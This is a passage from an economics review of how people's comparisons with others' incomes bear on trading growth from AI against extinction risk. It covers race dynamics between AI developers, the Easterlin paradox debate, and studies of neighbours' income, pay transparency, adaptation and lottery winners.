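AI developers may care much less about status than about profit, or about what a hostile government would do if it got powerful AI first. The game works the same way whatever makes the lead worth 0.3 units, but the motive affects the sum of everyone's gains and losses. One developer's gain in status is the other's loss, so the two cancel out. Profits may partly reflect better products, which benefit customers.

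The security argument for rushing is harder to dismiss. Suppose a careless rival will rush regardless of what others do, and the world would face a 6% risk of extinction if that rival led. If a more careful developer could reduce the total risk to 4% by rushing to overtake it, doing so would be better for everyone.

Surveys might establish that people care a great deal about their neighbours' incomes, but they would not measure how much a company or a government values being first. The weight people give to such comparisons affects what growth and safety spending are worth to the public, while the value of a lead affects how hard developers race. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the competition in AI is about status.

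### Whether faster growth makes people safer

Trading growth for safety makes sense only if slower growth is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that slower growth may not be safer if dangerous technology already exists. A society that stopped developing today would live with nuclear weapons forever, and a small risk repeated every year makes catastrophe almost certain eventually. Faster development could bring protective technology sooner. It would also make people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

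An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), shows how wealth could reduce risk. Each year, a planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety that year. While people are poor, the planner gives up nothing, and the risk rises as technology advances. Later, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner spends heavily on safety and the risk falls. In their example, with 2% growth and a curvature (γ) of 1.5, the risk is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and jumping ten years ahead would raise this by 0.7 percentage points. The risk falls fast enough for long-term survival to be possible only if γ is above 1. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the general pattern of societies giving safety more priority over time seems consistent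 with the data.

The case for richer societies buying more safety is stronger when people compare their consumption with that of others. In a new calculation using the numbers from the original example, with ζ = 0.4 and Wendner's form, a planner who took comparison into account would start spending on safety roughly 15 years sooner than a government that went by what individuals would pay on their own, and the annual risk would eventually be about a third lower.

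With Turri's alternative, the difference could decide whether humanity survives. Suppose utility is logarithmic and η is 0.5. Individuals still value a 1% raise of their own as much as ever, but the value of being alive reaches a ceiling. A government that relied on their willingness to pay would therefore let the annual risk settle at a constant level, making catastrophe eventually certain. A planner who took comparison into account would keep reducing the risk as consumption grew, and humanity might survive. Without comparison, logarithmic utility makes catastrophe certain in this model.

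People's tendency to compare their consumption with others' does not weaken the argument that faster growth shortens the dangerous period. Someone who believed growth did nothing for happiness could still want fast growth for the sake of safety.

The argument is weaker for AI if the danger comes from developing the technology, as it does in Jones's models. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that running the same dangerous experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If running more of them at once makes each one more dangerous, faster growth raises the total risk. Their main results also assume that all technologies speed up together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up everything else enough makes catastrophe certain. An AI race could resemble this example if developers moved researchers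 from safety to capabilities.

They also assume that somebody sets safety policy sensibly, and accept that extreme policy failures could make acceleration dangerous. Nobody sets policy for the two developers in the game. Making both richer would not help if the value of the lead grew as fast as the value of being alive.

### Taxes and agreed limits

Frank's remedy for races over houses and cars is a tax on spending, or a higher income tax on top earners. He compares this with pollution charges, which let people who find it hardest to cut back carry on and pay, whereas a rule about the size of houses would treat everybody alike. Brekke and Howarth report an earlier result by Howarth that an economy with both status-seeking and pollution needs two taxes, one on consumption and one on pollution. The pollution tax should usually be higher than what individuals say they would pay for cleaner air.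 By the same reasoning, a tax on extinction risk should be higher than what individuals would pay for safety.

Governments may not know which activities to tax. In *Against Makeup?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson complains that Frank offers no evidence that the activities he wants to tax cause more wasteful status-seeking than those he wants to subsidise. Cooper and García-Peñalosa find that a tax on status goods works best when a government can identify them. If it can't, it may have to tax all research, which would also slow useful innovation.

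A tax on luxury spending would do little to slow AI developers who are competing for profit or security. In the game, a penalty would have to lower a rushing developer's payoff by more than 0.17 units, about as much as losing 16% of its consumption. The developers could also agree to be careful and check on each other, but one that is far ahead may refuse. If the weaker developer would have less than about a 20% chance of winning when both rush, it does better to be careful, and the stronger one can then rush alone and get 6.17 instead of 6. In *Cardinal Sins?*, the economist Ed Hopkins finds a similar obstacle in ordinary status competition. He shows that the rich can be worse off under the policy that maximises total welfare, because it makes them pay for the harm their spending does to people below them.

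An agreement to limit AI could set a maximum monthly risk of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a leading developer could stay below such a limit without losing its lead. The numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore allows each stage of development to arrive up to 12 months late, and sets the risk limit at close to 1% a month.

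In Gan's plan, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path, which takes a smaller share of its computing power because the total has grown. If safety research is about as productive as the forecasters' judgments imply, seven and a half months of it is enough, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. If it is only just productive enough for the plan to work, customers lose 13%, and the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. If its productivity is less than about 57% of what the forecasters' judgments imply, no policy can meet both the limit and the deadline.

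## National happiness surveys over decades

The oldest evidence on the size of the comparison weight ζ comes from national surveys in which people rate their own lives. If comparison with others cancels most of the benefit of general growth, happiness should not have risen much more in countries that grew quickly for decades than in countries that grew slowly.

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin first examined whether happiness rises as a country's income grows, when long records existed only for the United States. American happiness had risen for some years after the Second World War, then fallen back to about where it started, although incomes had grown a great deal.

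### What the paradox claims and how to test it

The Easterlin paradox combines two claims. The first is that richer people and countries are happier at any one time. The second, in its modern version, is that over the long run a country's rate of growth in happiness has no significant relation to its rate of growth in income. According to *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026), a review written after fifty years of argument, researchers broadly agree on the first claim but still dispute the second.

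The paradox can hold even if happiness rises, as it has in most of the countries with long records. *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* (Plant, 2022) notes that wellbeing has gone up in recent decades, but that countries with faster economic growth do not seem to have had faster gains in wellbeing. A rise in both income and happiness within one country is therefore weak evidence against the paradox, because income nearly always rises over several decades and so coincides with anything else that rises.

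Happiness here means a person's judgment of their life as a whole, not their mood on the day. The World Values Survey asks people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 1 to 10. The Gallup World Poll asks people to imagine a ladder, with the worst possible life at 0 and the best at 10, and to choose the rung they stand on.

The test has three steps:

1. For each country, fit a straight line through the average answers from all its surveys. The slope is the yearly change in happiness.
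2. Calculate the average yearly growth of real income per person between the first survey and the last.
3. Compare countries, to see whether those with faster growth in income also had steeper lines for happiness.

Fitting a trend line removes recessions and recoveries, when income and happiness move together. American happiness fell to the lowest level on record in the recession of 2007–2009 and recovered with the economy. Someone who looked only at the recovery would conclude that growth makes people happier, when it may only have returned them to their earlier level of happiness. Easterlin recommended periods of at least ten years, and preferably longer, so that each record covers a full business cycle.

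### The hundred-year estimate

Easterlin and O'Connor applied this test to two sets of surveys in *The Easterlin Paradox*, a 2022 handbook chapter. The first set, from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, covered 67 countries, with records of 12 to 39 years. The second, from Gallup, covered 123 countries but only 12 to 15 years. They treated some formerly communist countries separately, which left 54 countries in the first set and 96 in the second.

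In the first set, an extra percentage point of yearly growth was associated with an extra 0.001 points of happiness a year. At that rate, a country would have to grow one percentage point faster for 1,000 years to gain one point on the scale. In Gallup's data the figure was 0.002, which implies 500 years. The largest estimate for any group of countries was 0.01, for the formerly communist countries in Gallup's data, which implies 100 years. None of the three differs significantly from zero, and Easterlin and O'Connor consider even the largest too small to matter.

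By the largest estimate, an extra percentage point of annual growth would take a century to raise average happiness by one point. By then, people would be about 2.7 times as rich as they would otherwise have been. A one-point gain from that increase in income is large on a scale where the happiest countries average just under 8 and more than 50 countries average below 5.

The table shows the gains that the main estimates imply from doubling everyone's income and from growing at 10% instead of 2% for 40 years, which is how long the boom lasts in Jones's model with logarithmic utility. These conversions are new calculations, and they assume that each estimate would hold at much higher growth rates.

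| Estimate | Happiness points a year per extra percentage point of growth | Gain from doubling everyone's income | Gain from 40 years at 10% instead of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easterlin and O’Connor, World Values data, 54 countries | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| Easterlin and O’Connor, Gallup data, 96 countries | 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| Veenhoven and a co-author, 48 countries | 0.0035 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| World Values data, all 67 countries | 0.005 | 0.35 | 1.6 |
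| Easterlin and O’Connor, Gallup data, formerly communist countries | 0.01 | 0.69 | 3.2 |

To turn these figures into a comparison weight, we also need to know how much one person gains from a doubling of income when nobody else's income changes. Suppose the gain is half a point, and comparison is the only reason a shared doubling adds less. The first estimate then implies a ζ of about 0.86, the second 0.72, the third 0.51 and the fourth 0.31, while the last implies no comparison effect. In Jones's simple model, the planner stops using the AI at a ζ of 0.4, so these estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The half point is an assumption, and measuring the actual gain requires studies of individuals.

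Easterlin and O'Connor's estimate of 0.001 has a standard error of 0.002, so the data are compatible with values from about −0.003 to 0.005. The Gallup estimate could be as high as 0.008. These estimates rule out a strong link between growth and happiness in the countries studied, but they are too imprecise to show whether there is a weak link or none.

### Why researchers disagree

The best-known challenge came from the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), which they later updated with Daniel Sacks. They find that happiness rises with the logarithm of income between people, between countries and over time. On this view, doubling income adds about as much to happiness in a rich country as in a poor one, and about as much over time as between countries.

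Easterlin and O'Connor reply that Stevenson, Wolfers and Sacks measured recoveries instead of trends. The three used the first four rounds of the World Values Survey although a fifth was available, which left most countries with about a decade of data. They also divided the Eurobarometer, a European survey that has run since the early 1970s, into ten-year segments, and the link they found there was not statistically significant. When Easterlin and O'Connor lowered their own minimum for Gallup records from twelve years to ten, a significant positive link appeared. Their result is fragile if a two-year difference can change it, though it changed in the direction they predicted.

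Ruut Veenhoven, a Dutch sociologist, has disputed the Easterlin paradox since 1991. Veenhoven and Vergunst (2014), in *The Easterlin Illusion*, analysed 1,531 survey results from 67 nations and found that an extra percentage point of growth went with 0.0034 points more happiness. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven, in *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations between 1946-2019*, kept only records that covered at least 20 years and contained at least ten surveys, which left 118 records from 48 nations, averaging 36 years. Income growth and happiness growth had a correlation of 0.28. The estimated effect was 0.0035, almost the same as in the 2014 study, so short records can't explain Veenhoven's findings.

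Happiness rose in 67 of these records and fell in 25. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven count this as evidence against the paradox, because they take it to predict equal numbers of each. It doesn't, since happiness may rise for reasons unrelated to growth. Their correlation is better evidence, but the 118 records include several for some countries, so they are not all independent. Among the 27 records, from 22 nations, in which surveys had always asked the identical question, the correlation fell to 0.17.

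They also overstate their own effect, concluding that growth at the usual 2.2% a year would raise happiness by a full point in 25 years. At their estimate of 0.0035 points per 1% of growth, happiness would rise by about 0.008 points a year, so a full point would take about 130 years.

The estimated effect of economic growth on life satisfaction depends most on how formerly communist countries are treated. After 1989 their economies collapsed, and people lost guaranteed jobs, health care and childcare. In 13 of these countries, World Values Survey data start near the end of the collapse or later, so they cover only the recovery. In those 13 countries, income grew by 5.1% a year and life satisfaction by 0.09 points a year, compared with 2.3% and 0.002 points in developed countries. The estimated effect of growth is 0.005 and statistically significant across all 67 countries, but falls to 0.001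 when the 13 are excluded.

Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven object that omitting countries with fast growth removes the best natural experiment available. Easterlin and O'Connor answer that these countries were recovering from a disaster that their surveys missed. They add that life satisfaction in the 13 countries rose by roughly the same amount whether a country grew quickly or slowly, which is easier to explain by the end of the upheaval than by income. This answer seems right, but 13 countries are too few to establish much by themselves.

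The choice of countries also affects the result in a less defensible way. In *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?*, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, repeated Easterlin and O'Connor's calculation under the original rules. The paradox largely disappeared when Founders Pledge classified one more country as formerly communist, and again when it used data up to 2020 instead of 2019.

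Changes in the surveys also add noise. Some rounds of the World Values Survey asked people about their finances just before asking about their lives, which can affect the answers. Adjusting for this made little difference to Easterlin and O'Connor's results. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven combine answers to similar questions, which gives them longer records but mixes real changes in happiness with changes in wording. Gallup's ladder may lead people to think about wealth and power more than a question about satisfaction does, which could strengthen the link between their answers and income.

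Long records give little support to the common view that growth makes poor countries happier but stops doing so once they are rich. Among 71 less developed countries in Gallup's data, the link between growth and happiness was weaker than in developed ones, and neither link was statistically significant. O'Connor reports that Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while average life satisfaction fell. Brazil's income more than doubled, with only a modest gain in happiness. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) also uses Gallup's data, covering over 150 countries from 2009 to 2019. O'Connor reports that an earlier version found a stronger link in low-income countries, but regards this as a short-run result.

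If comparison matters more as people get richer, as Turri suggests, and nothing else differed between countries, growth should raise happiness more in poor countries than in rich ones. The national records don't show this pattern, but they are too noisy to rule it out.

### Whether people have become harder graders

All these tests assume that a 7 meant the same thing in 1960 as it does today. If people's idea of the best possible life improves as their country gets richer, they may give the same answer while feeling better. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, call this rescaling and estimate how much of it occurred in the United States.

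Their method depends on a second question that American pollsters asked between 1959 and 2008, about which rung people had stood on five years earlier. In 1959, Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average. In 1964, they rated their current lives at 6.81 but their lives five years earlier at only 5.92, much lower than the rating people had given in 1959.

Part of this gap may come from poor memory. To measure this, Prati and Senik asked more than 1,600 Americans to rate their lives, then asked them two weeks later to rate their lives as of the first survey. The second rating was 0.12 points lower on average. People's understanding of the scale could hardly have changed in two weeks, so Prati and Senik treat the 0.12 as memory error and add it to every recalled rating. This raises the recalled rating for 1959 to 6.04, compared with the 6.58 that Americans gave at the time. With the corrected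 rating, Americans' wellbeing rose by 0.77 points between 1959 and 1964, instead of the 0.23 that their original answers suggest.

Prati and Senik then combine the changes between five-year periods from 1959 to 2008. The total depends on how the scale changed. If both ends of the ladder moved up by the same amount, wellbeing roughly doubled. If the best possible life improved but the worst did not, wellbeing rose to 17.2 on the 1959 scale, about 2.6 times its starting level. Real income per person almost tripled over the same period. Americans' unadjusted answers rose by 0.7 points, but most of that rise coincided with changes in the source of the polls.

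The main difficulty is that rising aspirations could produce the same answers. Easterlin thought that people asked about their past remember their circumstances, such as income, and judge them by today's standards. Someone who has become used to a bigger house will rate life in the smaller one as worse than it felt at the time. If so, the gap between recalled and original ratings measures rising aspirations, and Americans in 2008 may have felt no better than Americans in 1959. Prati and Senik accept that both explanations fit the data, expect that both are partly true, and don't try to measure the share of each. Their figures show how much wellbeing would have risen if rescaling were the whole explanation.

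The memory correction is less of a problem. It assumes that people misremember their satisfaction by the same amount over five years as over two weeks. Prati and Senik tested a similar assumption with British people's recollections of their income, and found the same average error after one year as after two. Income is easier to remember than satisfaction, so the assumption could still be wrong. But in their data, the error in remembered satisfaction would have to be about 0.8 points, nearly seven times their estimate, to eliminate the American gain.

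Better evidence for rescaling comes from Ukraine, where people rated their lives about the same in 2023 as in 2018, before the full-scale Russian invasion. In 2023, they also rated their lives five years earlier much more highly than people had at the time. With the correction, wellbeing fell by about two points. Ukrainians are unlikely to have felt as well during the war as before it, so their ratings probably stayed the same partly because they had lowered their standard for a good life. French people gave unusually high ratings in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, but the correction turns that rise into a fall.

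Prati and Senik also followed about 1,000 people in Britain for a year. Changes in the corrected measure correlated at 0.53 to 0.60 with how much better or worse people felt than a year before, compared with 0.34 for changes in the ordinary measure. This comparison favours the corrected measure, because people rated their past lives and said whether they felt better in the same interview, and may have tried to give consistent answers. The corrected measure also tracked events such as marriage or a new job more closely, but people who have just married may remember single life as worse than it was.

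The corrected American ratings rise by 90% to 160%, a gain large enough to call for caution. With logarithmic utility and Jones's starting value of 6 for a year of life, tripling everyone's income raises utility by 18%. The comparison is inexact because the bottom of the ladder is the worst possible life, not death, and because Americans' health, education and freedom also improved over those fifty years. Even so, a gain this large suggests that part of the correction captures something other than a change in how people use the scale.

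The difference between rescaling and rising aspirations matters greatly for the choice about AI. If people only rate their lives more strictly as everyone gets richer, growth still benefits them, and their flat ratings are no evidence of a high ζ. If their aspirations rise, the benefit itself fades.

### Other causes of flat happiness

Easterlin and O'Connor consider comparison with others the main cause of the paradox, because it could explain both why the rich are happier than the poor and why happiness stays flat during growth. Adaptation to one's own past income could also explain the flat trend, but on its own it doesn't explain why the rich stay happier. They would need more frequent raises than the poor to keep ahead of what they were used to.

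However, comparison alone does not easily explain why people in richer countries are happier on average. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots and nothing else mattered, the average person in a rich country would be no happier than the average person in a poor one. If they compared themselves with the whole world, a country that grew faster than the others should become happier, but according to the Easterlin paradox it does not.

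Easterlin argues that rich countries had a head start in more than income. The countries of north-western Europe industrialised first, had good schools and strong institutions, and were the first to adopt policies that support happiness, such as unemployment protection and a social safety net. On this account, their happiness today comes from those policies and not directly from their wealth. This may be right, but then comparison with others no longer explains the whole pattern, and a third factor could also account for much of what happens over time.

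O'Connor lists several ways in which growth may bring harms that offset its benefits:

- Growth may cause congestion and pollution, and the quality of food may decline.
- People may trust each other less and spend less time together, while the population gets older.
- Income inequality may rise. In studies that O'Connor cites, growth is more likely to go with rising happiness when inequality is stable or falling and people's social ties are holding up.
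- Workers may lose their jobs and their protection. In China during the 1990s, income grew very fast while unemployment rose and the state cut back welfare, and happiness fell. It recovered after the government changed its policies.

Some researchers think such harms also drive growth. In this theory, called defensive growth, people who have lost good company or clean surroundings work and spend more to buy private substitutes. For example, someone whose local park has become unsafe may pay for a gym. The extra work and spending raise income but do further damage, so happiness can stay flat even if people make no comparisons.

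Any of these causes could keep happiness flat, but they have different implications for AI. If comparison is responsible, the loss is unavoidable whenever everyone gets richer together. If unemployment and weak safety nets are responsible, governments could prevent much of it, and China's record suggests what could go wrong if AI makes a country rich while putting many people out of work. Japan's experience also suggests that safety nets matter. Happiness there was fairly stable during the rapid growth of the 1980s and rose during the slow growth of the 1990s and 2000s, an improvement that one group of researchers attributes to a larger safety net.

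A planner who attributed all of the missing happiness to comparison would therefore overestimate ζ. Separating the causes requires data in which one person's income changes while the neighbours' incomes do not, or the reverse.

### What the records can say about growth of 10% a year

No country that was already rich in these records sustained growth of 10% a year for long. Developed countries in the World Values data grew by an average of 2.3% a year. The fastest growth took place in countries that were poor when it began, such as China from 1990 and Japan from 1958. Happiness stayed flat or fell in both over about 30 years, and in India from 2006 to 2018. These are the closest precedents for an AI boom, but their growth brought food, housing and factory jobs, while AI growth in the United States would presumably bring something else.

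Estimates based on ordinary growth are also unreliable when extended to 10% growth. The largest implies that 40 years of such growth would add 3.2 points. Americans rated their lives at 7.28 on average in 2008, so this would take the average above 10, the top of the scale. The smallest implies that making everyone 24 times richer than they would have been with 2% growth would add 0.3 points. This range is too wide to settle whether growth justifies a risk of extinction.

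Even a perfect version of Easterlin's test could miss some of the benefit of fast growth. In the models of habit formation, people who adapt fully are happier the faster their consumption grows, but their happiness stays flat at any steady growth rate. A country growing steadily at 10% would be happier than one growing at 2%, but happiness would have no trend in either. The test compares trends, so it would find no relation between growth and happiness.

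Most of the gain would arrive in the first ten years after growth sped up, while people's habits were still adjusting. A survey that began later would miss it, and one that covered several decades would show it only as a slight upward slope. To detect the gain, researchers would need to compare happiness levels in similar countries that grew at different rates, but countries with such different growth rates usually differ in many other ways.

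The records also cover only people who were alive to answer, so they don't measure the benefit of longer lives. In Jones's second model, longer lives justified taking far more risk than extra consumption did.

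## Studies of individuals whose own or neighbours' income changed

Studies of individuals can separate comparison from adaptation, which national happiness records can't do because almost everyone's income rises together in a growing country. If someone becomes less satisfied when their neighbours get richer and their own income stays the same, the likely cause is comparison. Adaptation is the likely cause if someone gets a raise that nobody else gets and the gain in satisfaction fades over the following years.

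The table shows how much utility each explanation predicts when incomes double. It assumes logarithmic utility and a weight ζ of 0.5 on either neighbours' consumption or the person's own past consumption.

| Whose income doubles | Comparison, at once | Comparison, years later | Adaptation, at once | Adaptation, years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person's own | +0.69 | +0.69 | +0.69 | +0.35 |
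| Only the neighbours' | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone's | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.69 | +0.35 |

Both explanations predict that a person will be 0.35 units better off years after everyone's income doubles, so records that span decades look the same under either. Their predictions differ when only some people's incomes change.

### Richer neighbours

In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2004), an early version of a 2005 journal article, Luttmer matched a survey of about 10,000 Americans to average earnings in their local areas, which had about 150,000 inhabitants each. Respondents rated their happiness from 1 to 7 in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. The main results use 8,944 observations of people who had a spouse or live-in partner in both rounds.

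Luttmer predicted each area's earnings from its mix of jobs in 1990 and what those jobs paid in other states. He did not use actual local earnings because a local event, such as a factory closure, could lower both earnings and happiness.

Luttmer estimates that doubling a household's own income raises its happiness by 0.25 points, and doubling its neighbours' earnings lowers it by 0.19. If everyone's income doubled, the net gain would be only 0.06 points. This difference is not statistically significant, so the neighbours' gain could completely cancel the household's own.

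The estimate for own income is the less certain of the two. Luttmer's main equation gave a figure only a third as large, probably because people misreport their incomes and because the equation counted home value and renting separately, though both also reflect income. That smaller figure would imply that neighbours' earnings mattered more than a household's own. Luttmer corrected for both problems by leaving out home value and renting and predicting each couple's income from their jobs. Any estimate of ζ from survey data depends on a similar correction.

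Unhappy people might also be more likely to move to rich areas. To check, Luttmer compared people with themselves about five years earlier. The effect of neighbours' earnings was about the same size, but significant only at the 10% level. Luttmer also ran the most informative test, which looks at people who stayed in the same place while their neighbours' earnings changed, but the result was too imprecise to be useful.

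Other tests support the finding. Higher local earnings might raise local prices, so Luttmer also ran the analysis with measures of people's own income that don't vary with local pay. The effect shrank but remained significant. Competition for housing probably isn't the cause, because renters and homeowners reacted alike even though rising house prices hurt renters and make owners richer. The reaction was stronger among people who spent time with their neighbours at least once a month than among those who rarely did, but it was no stronger among people who often saw friends from elsewhere. Graduates seemed to mind the earnings of other graduates, and non-graduates those of other non-graduates, though the sample was too small to be sure.

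Someone with rich neighbours might feel as well as before but judge their life by a stricter standard, as Prati and Senik suspect Americans have done over the decades. Luttmer looked for effects on outcomes that depend less on such standards. People in high-earning areas worried more often about paying their bills and argued more with their partners about money. But they did not report worse health or, on average, score significantly higher on a depression scale. Satisfaction with home, finances and leisure time accounted for nearly all of the effect on happiness. Richer neighbours therefore seem to make people less content with what they have, without much apparent harm to their mood or health.

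*Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) uses American Gallup data to show that higher incomes in a person's ZIP code (a postal district) go with greater wellbeing, while higher incomes across the whole metropolitan area go with less. The paper lists four ways other people's incomes could affect wellbeing: by paying for better public services, by raising the cost of living, by changing what people expect to earn in future, or directly, through comparison or altruism.

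Luttmer's estimate combines all four effects. If rich neighbours bring good schools, the harm from comparison must be larger than the estimate, because the benefit of those schools offsets some of it. But growth for everyone would also pay for better schools, so the combined effect may be the more useful figure for AI growth.

### Finding out what other people earn

People can also learn that they earn less than others even when nobody's income changes. In 2001, Norwegian tax records became easy to search online, so people could look up what others earned. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, Perez-Truglia (2020) found in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* that this transparency widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

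By these figures, between a sixth and a quarter of the gap in wellbeing between rich and poor after 2001 came from making incomes easier to see. Comparison probably accounts for a larger share, since Norwegians could already see each other's houses and cars. But transparency may also have widened the gap by changing how people treated each other. Nor can we tell from a wider gap whether average wellbeing fell, because the rich may have gained as much as the poor lost.

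An experiment in California measured the two groups separately. In 2008, the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper set up a website that listed the pay of every state employee. For *Inequality at Work* (2011, published in a journal in 2012), Card, Mas and colleagues emailed randomly chosen staff at three University of California campuses to tell them about the site. A few days later they surveyed all the staff, with a main sample of 6,411 people. The email raised the share of people who had used the website from 19% to nearly half. Of the new users the researchers asked, 87% had looked up colleagues in their own department.

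The email made people less satisfied if they earned less than the median for their department and type of job. An index of their satisfaction with pay and work fell by a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. The lowest-paid quarter accounted for most of these effects. Since the email led only about 28% of people to visit the site, the effect on those who did visit could be up to 3.6 times as large. People who earned more than the median were no more satisfied than before.

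The reaction of low-paid staff to their colleagues' salaries suggests that they cared about relative pay itself. If they had mainly taken those salaries as good news about their own future pay, they would have become more satisfied.

Only about a fifth of the staff answered the survey, and those who had received the email were about four percentage points less likely to respond. A decoy email about the pay of top administrators reduced responses by at least as much, which suggests that people were tired of emails rather than upset by what they had learned. A larger limitation is that the survey came only days after the email, so it can't show whether the dissatisfaction lasted.

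If people dislike being behind but get little pleasure from being ahead, the growth models need changing, because in them comparison takes the same share of the gain from everyone who shares in growth. Under the Californian pattern, a well-paid person would lose nothing when others get the same raise, because being ahead was never part of the benefit. A low-paid person would lose the relief of catching up. The evidence for this pattern is mixed, however. Luttmer found that richer neighbours had similar effects on people above and below the local average. Card and colleagues also found that well-paid professors became more satisfied when the comparison was with professors across the whole campus instead of in their own department.

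The Dutch Postcode Lottery draws a single postcode, typically about twenty homes, and gives cash and a BMW to the residents who bought tickets. Peter Kuhn and three co-authors (2011) found that neighbours without tickets were no less happy than other people, though those living next door to winners spent more on cars. The winners were not measurably happier six months later, so the study probably couldn't have detected a smaller effect on their neighbours. A single windfall also differs from a lasting difference in earnings, and people may resent a neighbour's lottery win less than higher pay.

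### When other people's success is good news

In the 1970s, the economist Albert Hirschman described drivers stuck in a two-lane tunnel who become hopeful when the other lane starts to move, because they expect to move soon too. If their own lane stays still, they become angry. This tunnel effect might explain why French workers were happier when the median wage in their firm was higher. People could react to their neighbours' success in the same way.

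Age seems to affect which reaction is stronger. *Positional Concerns through the Life Cycle* (Akay and Martinsson, 2012) used about 150,000 observations from a panel survey that has followed German households since 1984 to estimate how life satisfaction varied with the average income of similar people in six age groups. Young people were unaffected, or even more satisfied, when similar people earned more. In middle age, higher incomes among similar people reduced satisfaction, and the effect grew as people got older. Differences between generations explained only part of the pattern. In survey experiments with Swedish adults, concern about relative position also rose with age for income and cars, but fell for leisure time. Luttmer's results also point to a weaker effect among people aged 30 or under, although the differences between age groups were not significant.

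The tunnel effect comes from the raise that people expect for themselves. The planner already counts that raise when it arrives, so the effect is not an extra benefit of AI growth. It also hides some of the comparison among the young, so their true comparison weight may be higher than these estimates suggest. If AI made its owners rich while other people lost their jobs, those people would see others get ahead while they did not.

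Akay and Martinsson report that other people's incomes reduce wellbeing in rich Western countries, but that results from developing and formerly communist countries are mixed. Turri's alternative model implies a similar pattern, with comparison mattering less where people are poorer. The tunnel effect explains the pattern equally well, because a neighbour's success may be especially encouraging in a fast-changing economy. In some poor villages, people also depend on each other's help, so a neighbour's good fortune may benefit them directly.

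In *Mobile but Miserable*, a study of American counties, Allmis, Elliott and colleagues (2026) suggest that people's wellbeing also depends on who their friends are. Social mobility is high where children's later incomes depend little on their parents'. In the third of counties with the least mobility, more mobility goes with greater wellbeing (a correlation of 0.27). In the third with the most, it goes with slightly lower wellbeing (−0.08). They suggest that people suffer when they consume less than their friends, and that where mobility is high, friends who grew up together can end up with very different incomes. The second correlation is weak and counties differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

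In their model, unlike the ratio form, the harm from comparison depends on the absolute gap in consumption between friends, so AI growth can increase it. Suppose that two friends consume $40,000 and $60,000 a year and that AI multiplies both figures by ten. The gap grows from $20,000 to $200,000, so the poorer friend suffers more from comparison. In the ratio form, the harm would stay the same. The harm in their model therefore depends on how unequal people are when growth arrives, and friends who started with equal consumption would not suffer from comparison at any level of wealth.

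### Whether the benefit of a raise fades

The best-known evidence for adaptation comes from the same German panel. In *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, Di Tella, Haisken-DeNew and MacCulloch (2010) followed 7,812 people from 1984 to 2000 and compared the effects on happiness of income and status, measured by occupational prestige. The benefit of higher income faded over the following four years, but they found no significant fading of the benefit of higher status.

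Di Tella and colleagues measured income and status in standard deviations, a unit for how much people differ from one another. In the year of a change, a rise of one standard deviation in status improved happiness as much as a rise of 0.52 standard deviations in income. Over five years, it matched a rise of 2.85 standard deviations in income. If the effect of status stayed the same, the long-run effect of income was about 18% of its initial effect.

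Di Tella and colleagues' result fits the idea that people get used to money but not to rank. But a prestigious job usually brings other lasting benefits, such as interesting work and security, so the lasting effect of status is only partly evidence that people care about how they compare with others. The study also found that people on the political left adapted to income but not status, while people on the right adapted to status but not income. Dividing a sample into small groups often produces such differences by chance.

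Di Tella and MacCulloch, in *Happiness Adaptation to Income Beyond Basic Needs*, add data on more than 600,000 people in European countries from 1975 to 2002. They find that higher incomes do not make wealthy Germans or the richer half of European nations lastingly happier, apparently because people adapt. Adaptation in those nations may take more than five years, so a raise could make people happier for several years before the effect disappeared.

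These studies rely on ordinary changes in income, which don't happen at random. A promotion may bring longer hours whose drawbacks become clear only later. Colleagues may also get the same raise a year or two afterwards. The benefit to the first person would then fade because of comparison, but a researcher who saw only that person's income would attribute the fading to adaptation.

Lotteries avoid most of this problem, because chance decides who wins. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players. They fixed their methods of analysis in advance, so they could not choose whichever method gave a striking result. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and this gain showed no sign of fading over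 more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Lindqvist and colleagues conclude that much of the lasting gain in life satisfaction comes from winners' satisfaction with their finances.

The Swedish and German results are hard to reconcile. The difference between judgements and feelings doesn't explain the conflict, because the German survey also asked people how satisfied they were with their lives as a whole. People may value the security of wealth for longer than they value a higher salary, or the effect of the German raises may have faded for reasons other than adaptation. The Swedish design is stronger, since it depends less on assumptions about why incomes changed.

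A lottery winner gets ahead of friends and neighbours and can stay ahead, so a comparison model also predicts a permanent gain. If everyone won at once, nobody would get ahead in this way, so lasting gains for lottery winners do not mean that gains from AI growth would last.

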